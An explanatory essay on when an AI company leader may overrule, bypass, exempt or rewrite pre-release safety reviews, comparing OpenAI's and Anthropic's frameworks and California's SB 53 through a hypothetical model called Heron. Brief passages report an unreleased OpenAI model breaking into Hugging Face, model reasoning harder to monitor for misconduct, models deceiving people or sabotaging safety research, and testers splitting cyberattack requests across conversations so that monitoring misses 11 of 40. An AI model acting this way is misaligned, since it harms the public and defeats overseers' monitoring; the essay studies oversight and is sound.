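# Overruling and Bypassing AI Safety Reviews: When a Leader's Decision to Release Is Legitimate

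## Safety reviews before release, and four ways a leader can depart from them

An AI safety review is the set of tests, reports and expert judgements that a company's own rules require before it releases a model or lets its staff use it widely. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models write most of these rules themselves and publish them as safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The frameworks all set capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold needs extra protections.

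The reviewers and the person who decides on release are usually different people. When a model is released against the reviewers' advice, a leader with the authority to decide may have read the advice, rejected it and formally accepted responsibility for the consequences, or the review may never have been properly carried out. Customers cannot tell which happened, because they see a new model either way. The difference matters to a board, a court or an employee trying to work out later who took the risk.

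### From test results to a decision

OpenAI is a convenient example because it has published each step of its procedure. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with automated capability tests in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. The framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers use a variant of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. They compare the scores with levels the company set in advance and put the results in a Capabilities Report.

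The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of company leaders from different departments. Its members weigh the scores together with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. They may conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which can involve expert attackers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. They list the ways the proposed release could lead to severe harm, match each one to a protection, and give evidence that the protection works. They also estimate the residual risk, or what remains with the safeguards in place. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes stronger ones or a more limited release.

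Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the residual risk. Risk acceptance here means a named person's decision to proceed with a stated residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Outsiders could follow much of this sequence in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that, after testing an unreleased model, Astra, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its framework. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while engineers strengthened the protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident, according to *Pacing model development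 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that by September 1 the company had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were now sufficient. OpenAI released Astra two days later with a summary of the findings, *Safety overview* (2026), which said that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor for misconduct than its predecessor's.

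Both September posts use "we" for the company throughout. Neither mentions the SAG or names the person who accepted the residual risk, so readers cannot tell from them whether the reviewers recommended this release or wanted something more first.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that far less is known about how developers decide to use a model internally than about public releases, even though the most advanced systems often go into internal use first.

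### Advice or a veto

The decider can go ahead with a release when an advisory reviewer recommends delay, but not when a reviewer with a veto blocks it. OpenAI gave the SAG an advisory role and specified that it cannot "filibuster" a decision by withholding its participation.

The main argument for making safety reviews advisory is accountability. If one person decides, one person answers for the result. Once a safety group can block a release, people start to treat its silence as clearance. The executive then points to the reviewers, who point to the narrow list of risks they had to examine. A group that can block releases can also delay them, including those that reduce risk, such as an update that closes a security hole. The chief executive may also know things the reviewers do not, such as how a delay would affect the people waiting for the model. Finally, reviewers who know that a "no"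 will halt a launch may save it for the worst cases, while advisers can write down exactly what they think.

However, the chief executive has a launch date to meet and is under pressure from investors, a rival's announcement and the need for revenue. Most of the harm from a bad release would fall on people outside the company. A veto gives the final decision to someone under less commercial pressure.

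Reviewers' independence probably depends more on who appoints and removes them than on whether the rules call their output advice. OpenAI's leadership picks the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and members serve one-year terms. Even if the group had a veto, its members would still need the chief executive's goodwill to keep their seats.

Companies can also mix the two. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a provision of Anthropic's framework that works roughly like a veto for a single kind of argument. If the company's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other available AI systems already pose, the risk report must also be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is separate from the shareholders and elects most of the board. Requiring further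 approval here seems sensible, since a company in a race can nearly always argue that others are already doing the same thing.

### One model, four departures

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a model called Heron. Its safety reviewers hire testers to split a request for help with a cyberattack across several conversations. The company's monitoring misses 11 of 40 attempts. The reviewers want six weeks to repair the monitoring and test again, but the chief executive wants to launch on Tuesday, ahead of a competitor.

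In an **overrule**, someone with the authority to decide acts against the reviewers' advice after the review is complete. The chief executive reads both reports and the recommendation, then signs a memo saying that Heron will launch on Tuesday against the reviewers' advice. Only verified business customers will have access for the first month, which the chief executive believes reduces the risk enough, and the company will withdraw the model if anyone gets a multi-conversation attack past the monitoring. The company now has a record of the test results, the advice, the reasons for the decision and who made it. A board committee can understand the disagreement in ten minutes and reverse the decision, and the reviewers can check whether the memo describes their findings fairly. If Heron later helps someone shut down a hospital, investigators will know who decided to release it and what that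 person knew.

**Bypass.** A bypass is the release of a model with the required review skipped, cut short, or misreported as done. In this version, the chief executive hears how the testing is going after twenty attempts. The attackers' contract ends on Friday, and Tuesday's announcement describes Heron as fully tested. The remaining records are half a test log, a draft report without a conclusion, and an announcement that contradicts both. Nobody has written down a residual risk, so nobody has accepted one. The board has no reason to think there is anything to reverse. In practice, only the testers can contest the release, and they have to come forward to do it.

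Accountants have long drawn a similar distinction. COSO, the American committee behind a widely used framework for companies' internal controls, separates "management override" from "management intervention". In an override, a manager breaks procedure for an illegitimate purpose, such as inflating earnings, and usually leaves no record. In an intervention, the manager departs from procedure for a legitimate purpose, generally in the open. COSO regards interventions as necessary because nobody can design a process that covers every risk.

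Confusingly, the accountants' "override" resembles a bypass, while their "intervention" is closer to an overrule. These matches are inexact, because COSO's distinction depends partly on motive, whereas a team that skips a required test out of haste has still bypassed the review. An overrule also need not break procedure if the procedure gives the leader the final decision.

According to ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, auditors always treat management override as a significant risk, and a company can hardly build controls against it. The same difficulty applies to Heron, because a chief executive who can tell the testers to stop can probably also pressure whoever is supposed to record that they stopped.

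An **exemption by scope** is a ruling that a model or release falls outside the review rules and so needs no review. For example, someone at the company decides that Heron is only an update of last spring's model, and that last spring's Safeguards Report still covers it.

Many such rulings are correct. Companies often release small changes, and OpenAI ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures when it fine-tunes or compresses a model that fell below its High threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. Heron's exemption looks bad because nobody called the model an update until the tests went badly. The only record of the exemption may be one line in an email. If the ruling had come before the tests, there would be no test results either, and a critic would have little evidence. Whoever has a say in the classification is best placed to object. OpenAI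 gives ambiguous cases to the SAG, so under its rules the reviewers themselves would have to agree that Heron needed no review. If the product team makes the ruling, the reviewers may never hear of it.

A **rule change** is an amendment to the framework that removes or loosens a requirement a release would otherwise have to meet. On Monday the company amends its framework so that monitoring only has to catch attacks within a single conversation. Heron then passes, and the reviewers recommend release under the new rules. The records are the tidiest of the four cases, with a new version number, a changelog entry and a favorable review.

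Amendments can also tighten rules. Anthropic's public log of changes to its framework records that on April 29, 2026, the company gave the LTBT power to request outside review of its risk reports. Anyone can compare a published amendment with the old version and contest it, but perhaps not soon enough to affect the release. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European law, material changes go to the board's safety committee for oversight, and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days. On that timetable, a company could release a model the day after amending its framework and publish its reasons weeks later.

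### Five questions to ask of a disputed release

Real releases rarely have records as complete as Heron's, and the people involved seldom agree on what to call their actions. Five questions help classify the cases.

1. Was the review finished? A leader cannot reject advice that nobody has given yet.
2. Did the person who decided have the authority to decide? A head of product who launches over the reviewers' objections, where the rules reserve that choice for the chief executive, has overruled nobody.
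3. Did that person see the advice itself? A finding of 11 failures in 40 can pass through three managers and arrive as "safety has some concerns".
4. Did that person write down the reasons before the release? Anyone who writes them afterwards knows how things turned out. It helps if the reasons can fail: OpenAI undertakes to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding.
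5. Did someone able to reverse the decision hear of it in time? For a model that runs on the company's own servers, a day or two after launch may do, because the company can switch it off. If the company lets people download the model, only notice before the release counts.

The decision to overrule the Heron review passes all five questions, provided the board committee hears of it by Monday. The bypass fails the first. Under an exemption no review is due, so the first question doesn't properly apply, and after a rule change the release may appear to pass all five. In those two cases, the questions should be asked about the exemption ruling or the rule amendment itself: who made it, with what authority, knowing which test results, for what written reasons, and who could have stopped it.

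### Legitimate decisions can still be bad ones

None of the five questions is about whether the leader was right. Heron's chief executive could answer all of them well and still have misjudged the danger. Criminals might, for example, steal a verified customer's password in the first week. And a Heron released by bypassing the review might still run for years without hurting anyone.

A harmless outcome is weak evidence that a bypass was safe, because the harms in question are rare. Suppose each release that skips its review carries a 2 percent chance of severe harm. If the risks are independent, ten such releases will all pass without incident about 82 percent of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). A company with that record has learned very little about its methods, though its executives may well think otherwise.

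Judging the decisions directly would be better, but there is no agreed standard for doing so. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers apply their risk thresholds in different ways and often leave out a safety margin for errors in the tests. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers cannot choose their own. Without a similar standard for AI, outsiders can often establish whether a leader accepted a risk properly, but much less often whether the risk was acceptable.

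This relies too heavily on procedure. A leader who expects people to check only that a memo exists can defend a terrible decision in a well-written memo. Keeping the reviewers' full advice in the same file gives some protection, because a later reader can compare the leader's reasons with the objections the leader was supposed to answer.

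## What AI companies' safety frameworks let a leader decide

How far a leader may go against safety advice depends first on the company's own rules. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person they designate makes the final decision on a release unless the board steps in. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member who runs the company's framework. Both companies have published these powers and revised the rules around them since 2023.

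### OpenAI's board used to get the papers without asking

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the chief executive overrule the reviewers since its first version, a beta released in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). That version made the chief executive the default decision-maker on everything in it, with the power to decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

The beta differed mainly in how much information the board received. After the SAG assessed a case, its chair sent the case to the chief executive and shared it with the board, along with proposed next steps and the reasons for them. A Preparedness team sent the directors a monthly report. OpenAI also promised to give the board documents without being asked and to consult the directors when appointing SAG members. A director who read the file could compare the reviewers' advice with what the company then did.

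In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI kept the board's right to demand reports and reverse decisions. It dropped its promises to send the board documents without being asked, to give it a monthly report and to consult it on appointments. Directors can still get this information, but they have to think to ask for it. OpenAI may still send them the same documents voluntarily.

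Employees' access narrowed in a similar way. Under the beta, employees could see reports and decisions, with redactions. Under version 2, they may request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material, so they could still learn that the SAG advised against a release. Version 2 also replaced the beta's independent audits of test results, whose schedule the SAG could set, with outside evaluations that OpenAI arranges when it thinks a release warrants them and a suitable evaluator is available.

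The Preparedness team also lost its named role. The 2023 beta listed the team's duties at length, while in version 2, from 2025, OpenAI wrote only that "our team" develops the evaluations. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Disbanding it would have been hard to reconcile with the 2023 rules, which relied on the team for the monthly report and the scorecard of risks, but would probably be compatible with the 2025 rules.

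### Deciding without the advisers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets leadership make decisions without the participation of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so the group cannot block a decision by filibustering. OpenAI kept this one-sentence rule from the beta in Appendix B of version 2.

On a narrow reading, the sentence is sensible because it keeps advisers from blocking a release simply by delaying. If the SAG won't meet, or keeps asking for another round of tests because nobody wants to sign off, the chief executive can still go ahead.

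However, the power also applies when nobody has filibustered, because the sentence doesn't require the SAG to have stalled or even to have seen the reports. For example, the chief executive could schedule the SAG's meeting about Heron, the hypothetical model whose monitoring missed 11 of 40 attacks, for a Thursday and launch the model on the Tuesday before. This looks like a bypass, since the company would have released the model before its reviewers had finished. But the chief executive could reply that the rules make the SAG's participation optional, so the launch skipped no required step.

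That reply has limits, because elsewhere in version 2 OpenAI commits to running automated tests on every covered model before release and sending the SAG a report on the results. Appendix B lets the leader act without waiting for the SAG's advice, but it doesn't waive the tests. Launching Heron without the tests would therefore break the framework, though launching it after the tests but without the SAG's advice might not.

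Emergencies don't explain the wide wording very well either, because version 2 has a separate fast track for the SAG to review urgent cases. OpenAI could keep the protection against stalling and close most of the gap by letting leadership proceed alone only after the SAG has had the full reports for a stated number of days.

The SAG has more authority over some earlier steps than over the release. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and it settles unclear questions of scope. The SAG could therefore rule that Heron is a new model that needs a review, but the chief executive could then decide on its release without waiting for the review.

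### Overruling a judgement and waiving a commitment

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses whether they do, but leadership can reject its finding. Can the chief executive release a model whose safeguards the SAG found insufficient and still keep the promise?

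Whether a release keeps the company's promise depends on why the chief executive disagrees with the safety review. Suppose the chief executive argues in a memo about Heron that verified business customers are unlikely to split an attack across conversations, so the safeguards are good enough for this release. The chief executive has then overruled a judgement but kept the promise, because the person with the final say has concluded that the company met the promise's condition.

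In the other memo, the chief executive agrees with the reviewers that the safeguards are inadequate but launches anyway because a competitor is about to launch. Since they agree on the facts, the chief executive is waiving a commitment by deciding that it should not apply this time.

Appendix B clearly covers the first memo, but probably not the second. It makes leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks". The more natural reading of this phrase is that some risk remains even with good safeguards, and a named person has to take responsibility for it. If the phrase also included risks above the company's own limit, as the second memo would require, the limit would never constrain the one person who decides on releases.

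The two releases look identical from outside, so the leader's written reasons have to show the difference. Version 2 commits OpenAI to documenting the reports that go to the SAG and the SAG's decision and reasoning, but not to recording why leadership rejected that reasoning. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasons for major releases, but a public statement can explain a release without mentioning that the reviewers opposed it.

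The first memo is more useful than silence, even though every leader will probably write it, because it contains a factual claim about business customers that the reviewers can check.

A leader's discretion also depends on how precise the standard is. The word "sufficiently" leaves a lot of room for judgment, but OpenAI also tells staff to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, which leaves less. Suppose the Heron team had decided beforehand that monitoring must catch 90 percent of attacks. It caught 29 of 40, or 72.5 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall, since a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 57 to 84 percent. The chief executive could then no longer claim that the monitoring passed. He or she could honestly argue only that some other protection makes up for the shortfall, and the reviewers could examine that argument separately.

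The 2023 beta appeared to go further. OpenAI graded each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed release only at medium or below. A chief executive could not release a model graded "high" by deciding that high risk was tolerable. But leadership also had the final decision on changes to the scorecard, so a chief executive could have changed the grade to medium and released the model without breaking the rule. Such a limit is reliable only if someone other than the person it restrains decides the grade.

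Version 2 also lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. A chief executive who quietly lowers safeguards because of a reckless competitor has therefore ignored a legitimate way to respond.

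### A limit on "acceptable" risk

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, looks stricter. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds mitigations that lower the risk.

The framework also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. A risk counts if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A plausible attack that might kill 200 people would count, but falls below the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

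The word "acceptable" matters most to a leader who wants to overrule the reviewers. OpenAI describes tiers of capability and says it applies safety margins, but it does not state a maximum probability of any given harm. It refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who decides on deployment. The same chief executive therefore decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the ban applies only if they decide it is not.

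The framework's requirement of a documented justification constrains the chief executive more. A chief executive who overrules the SAG must leave a written case for the release, which version 2 never clearly required. However, the recommendations of the SAG and outside experts inform the justification only "as available and appropriate". If the chief executive decided before the SAG had finished, its recommendation would not be available, and the justification could be complete without it.

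Under the Preparedness Framework alone, a chief executive might argue that the authority to accept residual risk includes the authority to accept too much of it. But OpenAI also flatly states that it does not deploy models above the acceptable level of risk, which makes that argument much harder to make. A leader who writes "this risk is unacceptable, but we are launching" has broken that rule.

### Anthropic's two signatures

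Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the main document is a Risk Report, which covers all the company's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. Internal experts draft the report, and other staff then check it for weak methods, missing evidence and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report with this feedback and make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on what the company will develop or release.

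They then have to send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) promptly. The feedback is the most valuable of these because, if staff thought that the report understated a danger, the trustees can read the objection in the staff's own words. OpenAI's version 2 has no equivalent requirement, although its directors can ask for the SAG's reasoning. But Anthropic's trustees normally receive these documents after the decision, and "promptly" could mean the same day or two weeks later.

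Under this procedure, a leader has hardly anyone to overrule in the strict sense, because the policy creates no group like the SAG that recommends for or against a release. A researcher can comment that the document's case for safety is weak, but the chief executive and the RSO can approve the document anyway, without answering each objection.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the closest thing to a reviewer with a veto. If the RSO and the chief executive must decide together, the RSO's refusal should stop a release, but Anthropic has not written down what happens when they disagree. The RSO also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it with the chief executive, and receives reports of violations. To limit this conflict of interest, Anthropic lets employees report to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO, and a board member must receive any complaint about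 the RSO.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and many releases fall in between. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. However, the duty to send internal feedback to the board and the trustees is part of the procedure for Risk Reports. The RSO must still approve relevant releases, and the trustees get regular briefings, but a staff objection to a release between reports may have no guaranteed route to the trustees until the next full report.

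Anthropic has added an unusual check for models used only inside the company. If it starts using a model covered by the policy between reports, the next report must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. A leader who knows colleagues will reread the decision within months has some reason to write it carefully. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review process before internal deployment and another in which Claude, the company's AI model, reviews part of the risk assessment.

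The August report also breaks much of its argument into numbered claims, one of which is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Misalignment here means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Numbered claims are easier to dispute than a general assurance of safety because a critic can say which one is wrong.

### When competitors are part of the argument

Under Anthropic's rules, if the company justifies a decision partly by marginal risk while the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if marginal risk plays a "major role" in the justification.

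The RSO would decide what counts as a major part rather than just a part, because the policy gives the RSO judgment calls about interpretation. But the RSO is one of the two people the extra approval is meant to check. A report could mention competitors in only one paragraph out of fifty and still depend entirely on that paragraph. The trustees would see the report afterwards and could object, but by then the model might already have been released.

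OpenAI and Anthropic guard against the same excuse in different ways. OpenAI sets conditions on the outcome, such as staying more protective than the other developer, and lets its chief executive decide whether the company has met them. Anthropic sets fewer such conditions but involves more people in the decision, including its trustees. OpenAI's approach would be stronger if outsiders could verify that it is more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's approach is stronger if the trustees are willing to refuse.

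Anthropic must obtain an external review when a report covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and when the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The trustees approve the choice of reviewer and can also request a review themselves. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of when the board and the trustees do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. On that schedule, reviewers can publicly criticize a bad decision but will often be too late to prevent it. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the review before the board and the trustees consider the report.

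### What Anthropic stopped promising

On paper, Anthropic's earlier frameworks left less to the leader's discretion. According to GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels.

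Version 3.0 replaced this in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Instead, it must explain in its Risk Reports whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks.

Under version 2.2, a chief executive who released a model despite believing its risk was above the acceptable level would have waived a commitment. Version 3.4 often allows such a release if the chief executive acknowledges the high risk and explains why the benefits outweigh it.

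Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument has some merit. A promise that a company expects to break under pressure is also dangerous, because its leaders will be tempted to describe the risk as acceptable when it isn't. Version 3.4 removes part of that temptation by committing Anthropic to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk because of competitors' models.

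The new rule gives outsiders less to hold the company to. Under the old rule, a critic could argue that Anthropic had crossed a line it had drawn for itself. Now the critic has to show that the company weighed benefits against risks badly, which reasonable people can dispute almost indefinitely. Those benefits include the company's own survival, so it is uncomfortable to leave the comparison to its chief executive.

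Anthropic still has some firm commitments. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not know enough about other companies to tell whether either condition applies, so a leader who wants to avoid a delay may only have to remain uncertain.

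### The decision clauses side by side

| Framework | Who decides | Can they act without the reviewers? | What goes on paper | Who hears, and when | Who can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta, 2023 | Chief executive or designee | Yes | The SAG's case and reasons; reports and decisions | The board receives the SAG's case, plus a monthly report | The board |
| OpenAI, version 2, 2025 | Chief executive or designee | Yes, though the tests are still due | Reports to the SAG, and its decision and reasoning; public reasons for major releases | The board's safety committee can demand reports; employees can request a summary | The board |
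| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | As in version 2 | As in version 2 | A justification for accepting the risk, and the conditions under which it would fail | No deadline for telling the board about a single release | As in version 2 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 2026 | Chief executive and RSO together | No separate group gives a recommendation; staff comment on each Risk Report | The Risk Report, internal feedback, and the weighing of risks and benefits | The board and the LTBT, promptly after approval; both must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | No specific clause; the board keeps its general authority over the company |

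OpenAI's clearest advantage over Anthropic is that its rules expressly allow the board to reverse a decision or order a new course of action, so a director who wants to intervene doesn't first have to argue that the board has that power. Anthropic's rules are better at conveying dissent, because the staff's criticisms arrive with the decision. A framework that combined these provisions would be stronger than either company's.

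### Who can change the rules

A leader who cannot comfortably overrule the reviewers may try to amend the framework instead. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the ordinary decision process. The chief executive can therefore reject the SAG's advice about a rule as easily as its advice about a model, and the board can reverse either decision.

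At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A chief executive who wants to loosen a rule quickly therefore needs the board to agree in time. Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect.

Even technical amendments can change what a leader must do. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, clarifying that a model would not cross it if AI tools dramatically sped up the work but overall progress held steady or slowed because other sources of progress were fading. This is defensible because the threshold is supposed to detect runaway acceleration. But the threshold also defines a "highly capable" model, which helps determine when outside review is mandatory and when Anthropic has promised to delay.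 Revising the threshold can therefore change several obligations without changing their wording. The same update narrowed the guaranteed readership of the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

OpenAI's rules came under more direct pressure in the summer of 2026. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any model with Critical capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The appendix gives examples of safeguards only for High, the level below. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

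By August 7 OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had done so. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that eleven days later the company announced it was rewriting the framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. The promise to halt leaves less room for judgement than the one about sufficient safeguards, because OpenAI either had or had not specified a Critical standard before it continued developing Astra. If it had, it matters who approved the standard, because a leader who can write the standard for a model already in training can write one that the model meets.

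The same announcement included a more precise rule. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI made a new monitoring system mandatory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its most capable models. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost, according to Constantin. Whether the monitor is running is a matter of fact, so a manager who switches it off to save money cannot present that as a different opinion about whether the safeguards were sufficient.

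Leaders can also be stricter than their rules. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause even when its policy did not require it. Two days after the announcement, it still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. That version has no procedure for ending a voluntary pause, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could resume releases under the same rules as before.

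## What the law asks of a decision to release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also called SB 53 or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. Each company decides what to promise, and the state's Attorney General can sue if it doesn't keep the promise. Before 2026, an AI company that broke its own safety framework mostly risked embarrassment.

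SB 53 requires a framework from companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that earned over $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover ten topics, two of which directly concern a leader's decision to release a model. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also describe the internal governance it uses to make sure staff follow these processes. The Legislature did not specify who should decide, whether a safety group must advise that person, or how much risk is acceptable.

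A company that fails to comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can bring the case, and the company pays, not the executive who made the decision.

### Heron under California law

Suppose the company behind the hypothetical Heron model has a framework that requires finished tests and a recommendation from the reviewers, and then leaves the decision to the chief executive. A chief executive who reads the recommendation, rejects it and launches after the tests are finished has followed the framework. Overruling the reviewers this way is probably lawful, because SB 53 gives them no more power than the framework does.

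If the chief executive stops the tests after twenty attempts, the company has failed to comply with its framework. Announcing that Heron was fully tested is probably a second violation, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.

The fines for two violations would total at most $2 million. Even the smallest company covered by the framework duty earns about $58 million in six weeks, the delay Heron's reviewers wanted. The fines alone are therefore a weak deterrent, though a public lawsuit that exposes internal emails might be a stronger one.

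The ban on misleading statements also limits what a leader can say after a lawful overrule. The chief executive could not announce that the safety reviewers had cleared Heron. A post that accurately lists the tests but omits the reviewers' objection is harder to judge. A court might find the omission misleading, but California law exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable under the circumstances.

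SB 53 restricts the other two departures less. Each company writes its own criteria for when a modified model is different enough to need new disclosures, so calling Heron an update is risky mainly if the company ignores those criteria. A company that loosens its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need state approval and can release a model under the new rules without waiting.

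Enforcement against a bypass depends heavily on people who saw it happen. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities or certain colleagues about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone accused in the report. Heron's board might therefore learn of the bypass three months after the launch. Because these provisions cover employees, they may not protect the outside testers whose work the chief executive cut short.

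An employee whose advice the chief executive lawfully overruled has no violation to report, so the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that Heron poses a specific and substantial danger.

### Vague promises are safer to make

Two hypothetical companies test the same model, and each company's monitoring catches 72.5 percent of attacks. In its framework, the first company promises to catch at least 90 percent before any release. The second promises that its chief executive will consider the results and decide whether the safeguards are adequate. If both release the model, the first has broken its framework and the second has probably complied with its own, although the releases are equally dangerous.

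A lawyer at the first company would have good reason to suggest replacing "90 percent" with "adequate". SB 53 thus makes written commitments more reliable but also gives companies a reason to write weaker ones. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, said the legal minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

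Companies also have some reasons to write precise frameworks. A company still has to describe how it defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, and a framework that only promised good judgement might not meet that requirement. Precise rules can also protect a careful company, since it is easier to prove that monitoring caught 90 percent of attacks than that it was adequate. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is reasonable, because a number that legislators fixed in 2025 might be useless by now.

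OpenAI now keeps its legal commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published on May 28 and designates as its framework under SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI explained at the time that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore not violate the duty to comply, although a false statement about that promise could still be illegal.

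The two documents may serve different purposes, since the newer one also covers topics that European rules require. The newer document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment, so a court might treat those details as binding too. Still, a company with two frameworks can put its strongest promises in the one that is harder to enforce.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

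OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes it as the first that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The model succeeded in 80 percent of simulated network attack scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards against misuse by customers.

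According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the Midas Project argued that High cyber capability also triggered a requirement for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

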